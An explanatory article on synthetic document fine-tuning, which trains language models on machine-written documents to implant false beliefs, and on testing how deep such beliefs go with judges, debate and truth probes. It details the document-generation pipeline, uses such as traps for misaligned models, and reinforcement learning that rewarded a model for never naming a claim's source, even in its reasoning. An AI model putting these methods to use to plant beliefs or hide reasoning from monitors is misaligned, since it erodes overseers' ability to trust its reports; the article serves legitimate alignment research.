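# Why fine-tuning changes some beliefs of language models easily and barely moves others

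## What a belief is in a language model and how training changes it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. In the process it learns a great deal about the world, and developers can change some of this by training it further. How well that works depends on the claim. "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" is false, because the pull between two bodies falls with the square of their distance. "In 2022, Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf" is also false, because Johnson, an American golfer, joined the new league. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on tens of thousands of documents written as if the gravity claim were true, and another copy on as many documents written as if the golf claim were true.

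The golf claim was far more deeply embedded, judging by the results for its group (the paper scores claims mainly by group). Models mostly kept believing false but conceivable reports of recent events, even when the researchers told them to doubt what they had learned or had a second model argue against it. Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge were brittle. For example, the gravity model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

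### Predicting text, and what a model expects

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, for that token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training procedure calculates how each of the model's weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) contributed to the loss, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

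Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text using trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. Nobody marks the statements in these texts as true or false. The model learns to complete "the force falls with the square of the" with "distance" because that is how such sentences continue in the texts. Developers then usually train the model further to act as an assistant that holds conversations and follows instructions.

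The same probabilities measure a model's expectations before anyone tries to change them. Researchers prefer to work with the logarithms of these probabilities because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

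A claim's prior is the probability that a model gives it before the training meant to change it. To measure it, Slocum and colleagues ask the model, before that training, a question with one true and one false option, and read off the log-probability of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives 0.90 to "inverse square" and 0.01 to "inverse cube", and spreads the rest over irrelevant tokens. When the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the cube law gets 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, whose natural logarithm is −4.5. If the model gives 0.60 to the true report about Johnson and 0.30 to the false one, the false report gets one third, whose natural logarithm is −1.1.

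A low prior probably doesn't explain resistance by itself. Training pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token, so unexpected tokens get a stronger push. A document about cubic gravity should therefore move the model more at first than a document about golf. An explanation of resistance has to account for how a model can learn to predict the new documents and still give the old answer elsewhere.

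The pretraining consensus on a question is what the great majority of the texts a model first learned from state or assume about it. Textbooks state the inverse square law, and worked exercises, satellite calculations and simulation code rely on it without stating it. Johnson's move was covered mainly in sports news. The consensus is a property of the texts, so it can differ from the prior, which is a property of the model. One claim in the same study was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. The model's training texts ended before that date, so they held no consensus about the event, but the model could still assign one outcome a higher probability than another.

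### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

A language model believes a claim, in the sense used here, if it has a stable tendency to answer, reason and act as if the claim were true. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. A single completion is weak evidence of belief, because a model that has learned from novels, forum arguments and physics textbooks can continue all of them. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) use a similar working definition in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, the post that introduced much of the method behind the golf and gravity experiment. They count a model as believing a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact across a wide range of contexts. They call the definition loose and add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense.

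*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two philosophical views that define belief by behaviour. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a being has beliefs and desires if an observer can use them to make sense of its behaviour as rational. On either view, observable behaviour is the evidence for belief, and a machine could in principle have beliefs.

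People hesitate to say that language models have beliefs because models can behave so inconsistently. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) collect the complaints that models make contradictory decisions when the same problem is worded differently, say one thing and act on another, and state probabilities that break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder point out that people do all of this too, so they test how much consistency there is despite these failures. They give a model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease or whether to take a bet at certain odds. They then check whether a single number, read as a degree of belief, predicts answers that were not used to estimate it. It does so well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. This supports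 using the idea of belief to predict models' answers in the settings they tried, but it doesn't show what, if anything, inside the model corresponds to a belief.

A belief might belong to the trained model as a whole, to a single conversation with it, or to a character the model plays. The first matters most for studying training, because training changes the weights that every later conversation shares. A sentence in the prompt such as "assume that gravity follows an inverse cube law" can change many answers, but it doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends with the conversation.

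### Editing, fine-tuning and unlearning

Three kinds of intervention change a model's weights. One of them, knowledge editing, changes a few chosen weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, such as that the capital of France is Rome. An editing algorithm first looks for the place in the network that links the subject to the old answer, then computes a small change that links it to the new one. The algorithms differ mainly in how they choose that place and how they avoid affecting the rest of the model's behavior.

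Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a much smaller dataset. It uses the same loss as pretraining and adjusts the weights in the same way. Nobody has to decide in advance where in the network a fact is stored, because the training data determine how the weights change.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, usually because that knowledge is dangerous, while keeping the rest. Some methods penalise the model for producing the unwanted answer or disturb its internal processing of the topic. Wang and colleagues instead tried overwriting the true information with false information, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals receives useless instructions.

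Fine-tuning a large model in full means adjusting and storing billions of numbers. Most of the experiments on implanted beliefs therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA freezes an original matrix *W* and trains only an addition to it:

*W′* = *W* + *s* · *BA*

Here *B* is a tall, thin matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. *B* has as many columns as *A* has rows, and this number is the adapter's rank. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64, the size Slocum and colleagues normally used, has 64 × (8,192 + 8,192), or about one million. The low rank limits the kind of change training can make to each matrix, but the change still affects everything that passes through the matrix. Because training leaves *W* unchanged, deleting the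 adapter restores the original model exactly.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning, step by step

The golf and gravity models both came from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which means fine-tuning on many machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. The implanted claim is the claim that an intervention tries to make the model believe. Wang and colleagues list several reasons to make a model believe something false: to overwrite hazardous knowledge, to build test models with known false beliefs about their own situation, and to set traps that would expose a model with bad aims. Developers can also use SDF to teach true or desirable content. Anthropic uses it to train its Claude models on documents that agree with the constitution it has written for them.

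The procedure of Slocum and colleagues, which builds on that of Wang and colleagues, runs as follows.

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the gravity world, Isaac Newton discovered the inverse cube law and published it in 1687. In the golf world, Johnson turned down 200 million dollars out of loyalty to the PGA Tour, the established American circuit. The description also has to settle awkward consequences, such as whether the Earth's year keeps its length under cubic gravity. A short list of key facts sums it up.
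2. For each key fact, a language model proposes types of document in which the fact might naturally turn up: news articles, textbooks, academic papers.
3. For each type it then sketches ideas for particular documents. The numbers multiply quickly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which adapts the same procedure, starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes 33,000 ideas.
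4. The language model writes the documents in full. Those of Slocum and colleagues run to about 500 tokens each.
5. In a further pass the language model criticises and revises every document, to remove contradictions with the described world and leftovers such as an unfilled "[Name Here]".
6. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short tag at the head of every synthetic document and leave the tag itself out of the loss.
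7. They fine-tune the model on the mixture with a pretraining-style loss, which means that the model has to predict every token of every document, just as it did when it first learned from text.

A model trained on 40,000 documents about nothing but cubic gravity starts to mention it in answers to unrelated questions. The web pages and the tag are there to reduce this side effect. The tag lets the model learn that the topic is likely in texts that open with the tag, which makes the model less likely to raise it elsewhere. Apollo Research, in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describes dropping the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, because its tests of model behaviour required the implanted claim to come up without a direct question.

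The main experiments trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available assistant with 70 billion weights, on one claim each. The synthetic documents for a claim total about 20 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, and cost around 80 dollars to generate. They don't need to show an assistant answering a user. The model learns to predict articles and textbook pages, and any change in what it tells users has to carry over from that training. This makes SDF a better test of belief than drilling the model on the questions researchers will later ask.

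Other groups use different numbers of documents. Apollo Research uses about 9,600, but they are about four times as long, so the total is again near 20 million tokens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents for each claim in its SDF models, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses about 56,000, totaling about 200 million tokens. Claims that received the same training within one study can be compared directly, but across studies, a difference in how well training instilled a claim may come from the amount of training data, the model or the data mixture as much as from the claim itself.

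### Four things that can happen

An attempt to change a model's belief can have four outcomes. The model may keep answering as before, however the question is phrased. It may adopt the new belief only in some contexts, like the gravity model that calculated with the cube law and then called it false. The change may seem to work at first, with the old answer returning later, for example after further training on unrelated material. Or the new belief may last. The same four outcomes apply to unlearning, where the knowledge that training was meant to remove may remain, appear only in some contexts, or return later.

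Direct questions asked once, straight after training, cannot distinguish the last three, since all of them produce the new answer. Researchers have to vary the task and the pressure on the model to find a belief that holds only in some contexts. Measures of belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining, are meant to do this. To find reversion, researchers have to train the model further and ask again. The tests that separated the golf claim from the gravity claim used argument, scrutiny and unfamiliar tasks, with no further training after the implant. They show that claims like the golf one held across many contexts, but not how long they would have lasted.

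## How to tell a changed belief from a changed answer

Suppose a developer writes in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The model will usually repeat the figure. So will a model trained on 40,000 documents about 450°F cakes, but only this second model's weights have changed. Slocum and colleagues compare SDF models with prompted models because a good measure of belief should tell the two apart.

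Their measure, belief depth, has three parts. Generality is how much a model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that don't mention it. Robustness is how firmly the model keeps to the claim under scrutiny and argument. The third part is whether the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, represent the implanted claim the way they represent true statements from pretraining. The researchers tested 24 false claims. To give prompting a fair chance, they had Claude write 20 system prompts, as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. They also tried a knowledge-editing algorithm, which did poorly throughout.

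### Using the claim

The tests of generality use tasks that resemble the training documents less and less. In a downstream task for the cake claim, the researchers ask the model for practical work, such as code for a smart oven or a web page with a baking recipe. The request includes tools and realistic requirements, but the model has to choose the temperature. If it sets the oven to 450°F for a cake, it has acted on the claim.

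The researchers then ask a less direct question about causal implications, namely what temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery kitchen needs. The question isn't about cakes, but a kitchen whose ovens normally run at 450°F would need different precautions.

Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity from guesses about its parts, involve the longest chain of reasoning. The researchers ask the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that believes the claim should assume a shorter working life. In a made-up example, ten ovens that cost $20,000 each and last ten years cost an average of $20,000 a year to replace. If the higher temperature shortens their life to eight years, the yearly cost rises to $25,000.

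Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judges each response. It reads the response beside descriptions of the false world and the true world, and decides which one the response fits. For Fermi estimates, the researchers instruct it to disregard answers that only shift in the direction expected from the false claim. The reasoning must contain the claim itself, for example that 450°F is the normal working temperature. A higher total for a bakery would not count as evidence of belief, since such estimates vary for many reasons.

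SDF models passed these tests for most claims. Some implanted claims even affected answers to distantly related questions. The inverse cube law affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios appeared in an estimate of the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance.

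Models that were given the claims in their prompts did about as well. The one prompted with the Fibonacci claim also used it when estimating tuition. Generality rules out mere repetition, because a model has to work out what follows from the claim. But a model can also do that with a premise it has just read, so generality can't distinguish believing a claim from going along with it as an assumption.

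### Defending the claim

Robustness tests separate a changed belief from a changed answer. In one, researchers use a system prompt to tell the model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they show the model a passage that agrees with the implanted claim and ask what is false in it. In a third, the model debates a second model, which spends four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the claim is wrong.

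In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. One of the implanted claims was that it passed by 52% to 48%. When told to doubt what they had been taught, the prompted model immediately gave the real result, while the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed. When asked to criticise a text with the false result, the prompted model corrected it and added that 59% had voted against the amendment. The SDF model raised a minor objection about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then restated the false result. In the debate, the prompted model finally conceded that its account was "problematic", while the SDF model explained away every objection.

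For most of the other claims, too, the instruction to doubt lowered belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradict basic knowledge.

An SDF model might still have learned from its training documents only to pretend that a claim is true. To check, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It scored well on ordinary questions, but its score dropped when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then set up situations in which the false answer would cause real harm, so that pretending conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle technical falsehoods and false reports of events before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training texts end), the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did, so pretence alone doesn't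 explain the SDF results for those claims.

SDF models did give up much of their belief in implanted claims under one kind of pressure, when a web search tool returned a full account of the true facts. But for most kinds of claim, the original model gave up its genuine knowledge about as readily when the tool returned a full account of the false world. Belief depth means similarity to pretraining knowledge, so an implanted claim may be deep even if a model abandons it after reading an authoritative document. An agent that browses the web could nevertheless lose an implanted belief this way.

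### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to notice that a new belief conflicts with the rest of what it knows. The researchers tested this with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model trained to use such reasoning. They implanted six claims, among them the 450°F cake and the Kansas vote, and varied the amount of reasoning in four ways:

- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
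- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They told the model to think for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They fixed the number of reasoning tokens, cutting off longer reasoning and preventing the model from stopping early.

In every version, the model was told to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. Reasoning for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference to belief. Longer reasoning was not tested because the model only repeated itself beyond that length. In one trace about cakes, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, weighed it against 450°F and chose 450°F. Models reversed an initial position in at most about 10% of reasoning traces. On the more plausible claims, the reversals typically went from the true answer to the false one.

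The result may reflect how the models were trained, which limits what it shows. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning may not reward models for questioning their factual beliefs. A model trained to check its own knowledge might make better use of the same 1,200 tokens, or of many more.

### Reading the activations

Behaviour leaves open whether a model still represents a claim as false while it acts as if it were true. A truth probe addresses this directly. It is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations, usually with this formula:

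P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations at the last token of a statement, which is 8,192 numbers for Llama 3.3 70B. The weights *w*, which are fitted without changing the model, define a direction in the space of possible activations, and *b* sets the threshold. The probe classifies a statement as true if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

Slocum and colleagues trained the standard probe on 200 true and false statements about which category a company, an artist or a plant belongs to. They checked that it also sorted other simple statements correctly, then applied it to questions about the claims they had tried to implant. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false, for example "inverse cube" as true and "inverse square" as false. SDF met this test for most claims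 outside the most implausible group.

A persuasive system prompt also made activations for most of the false claims resemble those for true statements, although prompted models often dropped the claims when challenged. The standard probe therefore seems to register what the model treats as true in the current context. The researchers found further support for this when an instruction to doubt lowered the probe's belief score more in prompted models than in models trained with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

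The adversarial probe is a harder test because it is trained on implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and can use any direction that distinguishes them from true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. Each of the 60 topics, or domains, had its own set of true and false statements. They trained a probe on 59 domains, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every domain. A probe tested on the claim about Kansas could not succeed by memorising it, because that domain was left out of its training.

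The probe detected most implanted falsehoods. The only exceptions were the most plausible SDF claims, in all the domains about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and 3 of the 5 about events before it. For these, the probe found no direction that separated the falsehoods from genuine knowledge. This is good evidence that the claims were deeply implanted, but it comes from only a handful of domains, and a probe with more examples or a more complex classifier might still find a difference.

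### Does the gravity model believe the inverse cube law?

Different measures give different results on whether the model that learned cubic gravity changed its belief. The last two rows of the table are based on results for similarly implausible claims as a group, not for cubic gravity specifically.

| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Physics problems | The model calculates with the cube law | Belief |
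| Distant estimates | The cube law affects its estimates about planets around other stars | Belief |
| Critique of a text that states the law | The model identifies the law as false | No belief |
| Choice between full accounts of both worlds | SDF models do not reliably choose the false account | No belief |
| Adversarial probe | The probe detects the falsehood | No belief |

The model believes the inverse cube law if belief means using the law in calculations, but not if belief requires standing by the law on reflection. If belief has to be a stable tendency, the model doesn't fully believe the inverse cube law, because it stops treating the law as true when the task changes. It doesn't straightforwardly believe the inverse square law either, since it calculates with the inverse cube law. It has learned a new answer but can still give the old one, and the context determines which it gives.

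The question in the critique test implies that something in the text is false, but this hint helps only if the model can still use the knowledge that the training tried to replace. The Kansas model received the same hint and missed the error. The critique test therefore measures how much of the old belief survives. A model can score high on it and also on the physics problems, which measure how far the model has adopted the new belief.

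Conflicts of this kind also occur with beliefs that weren't implanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked takes essentially the same methods as checking any other belief of a model. It also suggests that whether a belief varies with context depends mostly on its content, and less on how the model acquired it. If so, the conflicting results come from something about gravity and would persist if the claim were implanted another way.

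The right measure depends on why someone wants to change the belief. A developer who overwrites hazardous knowledge with false information needs the model to fail the critique test, because a malicious user could ask it to find the errors. A researcher who wants to watch a model act on a false belief about its situation may only need the model to use that belief in ordinary tasks.

### What the probes and judges may get wrong

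A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones may learn some other property that also distinguishes them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on three new datasets in which truth does not coincide with properties that usually accompany it. In one, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct response, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. In another, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one. In the third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests, and many tracked probability or compliance with instructions.

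This matters for SDF because the training raises the probability of the implanted claim by design. A probe that tracked probability would classify the claim as true regardless of what else had changed. The adversarial probe is less prone to this error because the implanted true claims went through the same training as the false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained their own probe on simple facts and answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three tests, so better training data can evidently remove at least these faults.

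The layer at which researchers read the activations also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for simple factual statements can be nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true, and this problem disappears only in the middle layers. Slocum and colleagues read activations near the middle of each network, where this failure is less of a concern.

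The opposite error is to conclude that a model disbelieves implanted falsehoods when an adversarial probe has only detected the style of the machine-written documents they came from. The 20 implanted true claims guard against this because they came from the same kind of documents, so a probe that relied on style would misclassify them. When the researchers left these claims out of the probe's training, the probe caught more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, which confirms that SDF leaves a trace unrelated to truth.

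Even with the true claims included, some of the trace remained. The researchers split the probe's direction into features, which are patterns of activation that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some features responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to descriptions of things as normal and unsurprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have relied on this difference. A probe may therefore detect a claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief, so a claim that escapes detection has passed a stricter test.

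Behaviour and probe results can also conflict. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to take on historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They then tested the models on claims that were credible at the time but are now known to be false, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They scaled the probe results so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

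Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character moved the period's false beliefs up this scale by only 0.05, and the models defended those beliefs 14.2% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, which trains the character's outlook into the model from a written description, raised the defence rate to 62.3%, which suggests that these models hold many of the old beliefs, but it raised the probe score by only 0.124. The system prompt still assigned the character during the tests, so some of the defence may have been role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or the likelihood of a statement.

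The judge is another possible source of error. It is a language model itself, and its instructions differ between tests. On causal questions, it generally counts an answer that never mentions the false claim as belief in the truth. On practical tasks, it marks generic answers as ambiguous, and the researchers discard them. A belief rate of 60% on one test therefore isn't equivalent to 60% on another. Scores are also harder to compare because they leave out refusals. Asked openly about events after their cutoff, SDF models declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%.

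Multiple-choice questions offer a check on the judge, because scoring them takes no judgement. Their results were similar to those of the open questions, so the main pattern probably doesn't come from the judge. As further safeguards, Sutradhar and Roger don't tell the judge which account is false, and they check a sample of its decisions by hand (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*).

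### Training against the measure

All these tests become less useful once someone trains a model to pass them. Sutradhar and Roger ran into this problem while trying to build a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt, so that each new claim wouldn't need its own round of SDF. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false claims, each preceded by the slot containing the claim it was about. Then they filled the slot with claims the model had never seen.

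The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the slot or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims. It then rose by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of claims, reaching 0.86 after 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably helped. The rate was lower on claims from two public datasets, where it rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

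The model still sometimes wrote "the provided facts state" before using the claim. To stop this, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded the model for acting on the claim without ever naming its source, even in its reasoning. The belief rate measures almost the same thing, so a high rate after this training could mean that the model believed more claims or that it had learned not to mention their source. In one failed run, the belief rate reached 1.0 while the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

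Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked for evidence that the reward had not affected, using a Jacobian lens. A model turns activations into words only at its last layer. For each earlier layer, the lens uses a fitted matrix to translate the activations into the form they would have at the end, which shows which words they point towards. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after the original model had read a false claim in the slot, this count averaged 0.534 across the middle layers, against 0.007 for a true claim. In the model trained on documents, before any reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.013 and 0.010. An ordinary SDF model showed the same contrast, with 0.006 for its own implanted claim and 0.324 for claims implanted in other models.

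These readings suggest that the trained model no longer represents the claim as false. A lens fitted to the original model might misread a fine-tuned one, but refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same result. Two other results call for more caution. Training also lowered the reading for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the drop may reflect a general loss of sensitivity to falsehood there. And before reinforcement learning, the reading for a claim didn't predict whether the model would maintain the claim after a user twice said it was wrong. Under such pressure, the model was also less likely than ordinary SDF models to maintain its claims.

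After the same training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claim in about 90% of its responses, but the share that did so without citing the prompt never exceeded 20%. The larger model was mostly following the prompt, and counting only its answers would have made the two models look alike.

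## How plausible the new claim already is to the model

Slocum and colleagues used the same training for all 24 of their false claims, but the claims differed in how far they departed from what the model had already learned. They sorted the claims into four groups by a rough judgement of how hard each would be to implant, and the results largely followed that order.

### Four groups of claims

| Group | Claims | Example | Relation to the training texts |
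|---|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad in December 2024 failed | The texts end before the event, so nothing in them contradicts the claim |
| Before cutoff | 5 | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports contradict the claim, but general knowledge doesn't |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The claim sounds plausible but conflicts with technical knowledge |
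| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The claim conflicts with basic science or history |

Models readily took up the false claims about events after the cutoff, used them in practical tasks and kept to them when challenged. But training had little prior belief to change, since the original model already favoured many of the false versions. The researchers had picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the false version was often the outcome a reader would have expected beforehand.

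The claims about earlier events are a better test, because the model had probably read true reports of those events. Training overrode those reports in most cases. Models also applied and defended most of the subtle claims. The adversarial probe detected these, though it had missed most of the claims about events.

The egregious claims did worst in practical tasks, under scrutiny and on the truth probes. But they vary in how implausible they are, and include a wrong oven temperature for cakes as well as the claims that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places and that some honeybees break the sound barrier.

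Two further experiments weakened belief mainly in the egregious claims. In the first, the researchers put a warning at the top of every training document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims and had little or no effect on belief in the others, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. In the second, the researchers took models already trained on a claim and repeated the claim in the system prompt. This slightly strengthened belief in the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, but substantially weakened belief in the egregious ones. Perhaps an explicit reminder makes the model draw on knowledge that conflicts with the claim, and only the egregious claims conflict with enough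 of it for this to matter.

Sutradhar and Roger used the same four groups in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, with a bank of 10,280 machine-written false claims. Most of the egregious claims, which included one that light travels more slowly than sound, were again hard to implant. But their single model, which takes its claims from a slot in the prompt, also did poorly on claims about events after the cutoff. Their explanation is that the model knows nothing about such events from pretraining, so it attributes the claim to the prompt. Ordinary SDF worked better for this group. A model with no contrary knowledge accepts a claim easily, but it doesn't necessarily treat the claim as something it already knew.

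Plausibility also matters when the model isn't being fine-tuned. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes simulated networks in which some language-model agents spread fabricated claims to others. The agents accepted less plausible claims less often. They also resisted false claims more in rigorous fields such as mathematics and science, though they still accepted a substantial share even in mathematics.

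### Predicting success from the prior

Hand-made groups of claims may not match how plausible each claim is to a particular model. Slocum and colleagues therefore took two measurements on the original model and tested how well each predicted the belief rate after training for the 24 claims. The first was the model's rating of each claim from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true). The second was the claim's prior, the log-probability of the false option. For each measurement, they fitted an S-shaped curve, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1.

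The rating predicted success only weakly. The prior predicted it much better, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of belief (r² near 0.6). A ten-point rating may be too coarse. A claim with a probability of 0.001 and one with a probability of 0.00001 could both get the lowest mark, although the model is much further from accepting the second.

The correlation doesn't establish that a low prior causes training to fail, because claims with very low priors tend to have other things in common. For example, the inverse square law appears in far more texts than Johnson's choice of golf league, and far more of the model's other knowledge depends on it. Such differences may explain part of the correlation.

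The curve also predicts how strongly the model believes a claim after training, rather than how much training changed that belief. If training raised belief in every claim by the same amount, the claims that were more plausible to the model beforehand would still be the ones it believed more afterward. The prior would then predict success even though every claim was equally easy to shift.

If a strong prior is itself an obstacle, larger models should be harder to change, because they know more and hold much of it more firmly. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may be harder to convince for this reason. But when Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, two of them egregious, in models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, belief stayed level or rose with model size. They suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data, which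 could offset their firmer priors.

### How many documents a claim needs

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find out how much training it takes for a model to believe a claim. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. At 10,000, models scored high on open and multiple-choice questions about the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff. With more documents, scores kept rising for the egregious claims and on the harder test of choosing between full accounts of both worlds.

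Egregious claims also need more varied documents. The researchers changed how many different documents the model saw while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Using substantially fewer documents didn't weaken belief in the more plausible claims, but it did weaken belief in the egregious ones. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly write an "ignore below" comment in their code, and that 94% of reviewers skip the section it marks. Belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents about 20 times each instead of 40,000 documents once each.

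A little repetition can help, however. *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that, for a fixed total number of tokens, three passes through a smaller set of documents gave the best recall and the largest changes in behaviour in several experiments. The results are compatible, since three passes are far fewer than 20 and the heavier repetition harmed only the egregious claims.

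### Distance and push

An unlikely claim should need more training than a plausible one because its log-odds have to rise further. The log-odds of a claim with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 0.5 and negative when *p* is lower. A claim with a probability of 0.001 has log-odds of ln(0.001/0.999), or −6.9, and one with a probability of 0.2 has log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.4. To reach a probability of 0.5, the first has to rise by 6.9 and the second by only 1.4.

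Suppose that the model's choice between the false and the true version depends on a single score *z*, called a logit, and that *z* equals the log-odds of the false version. Each training document states the false version, so the loss is −ln *p*. Its slope with respect to the score is

d(−ln *p*)/d*z* = −(1 − *p*)

Training therefore raises *z* at each step by (1 − *p*) times a step size. At the first step, 1 − *p* is 0.999 for the claim that starts at *p* = 0.001 and 0.8 for the claim that starts at *p* = 0.2.

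But the first claim has five times as far to go, and the push on it is only 1.25 times as strong. With a step size of 0.1, the two claims progress as follows.

| | Claim starting at 0.001 | Claim starting at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to 0.5, in log-odds | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| First push, 1 − *p* | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| Log-odds gained after 21 steps | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Probability after 21 steps | 0.008 | 0.5 |
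| Steps needed to reach 0.5 | 79 | 21 |

After 21 steps, the unlikely claim has moved further in log-odds than the other one, but the model still gives it a probability below 1%. Someone who only asked the model questions would therefore think the claim was resistant to change. An unlikely claim produces a large gradient, so its log-odds should change quickly at first. In this calculation, it is resistant only because its log-odds have further to move before the claim becomes likely.

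The calculation is consistent with the need for more documents, but it can't explain why the language model gives up its belief in cubic gravity under scrutiny. In this simple model, a claim that has reached a probability of 0.99 is equally secure whatever its initial probability.

In real training, the push also depends on how probable the claim is at that point in the document. If a textbook chapter has already mentioned the inverse cube law twice, a third mention is likely and gives only a small push, even if the model would reject the law when asked directly. Repeating the same documents should have a similar effect once the model begins to memorise them. The push may therefore become much smaller before the model's answer to a direct question has changed much, which could be one reason why egregious claims need new documents.

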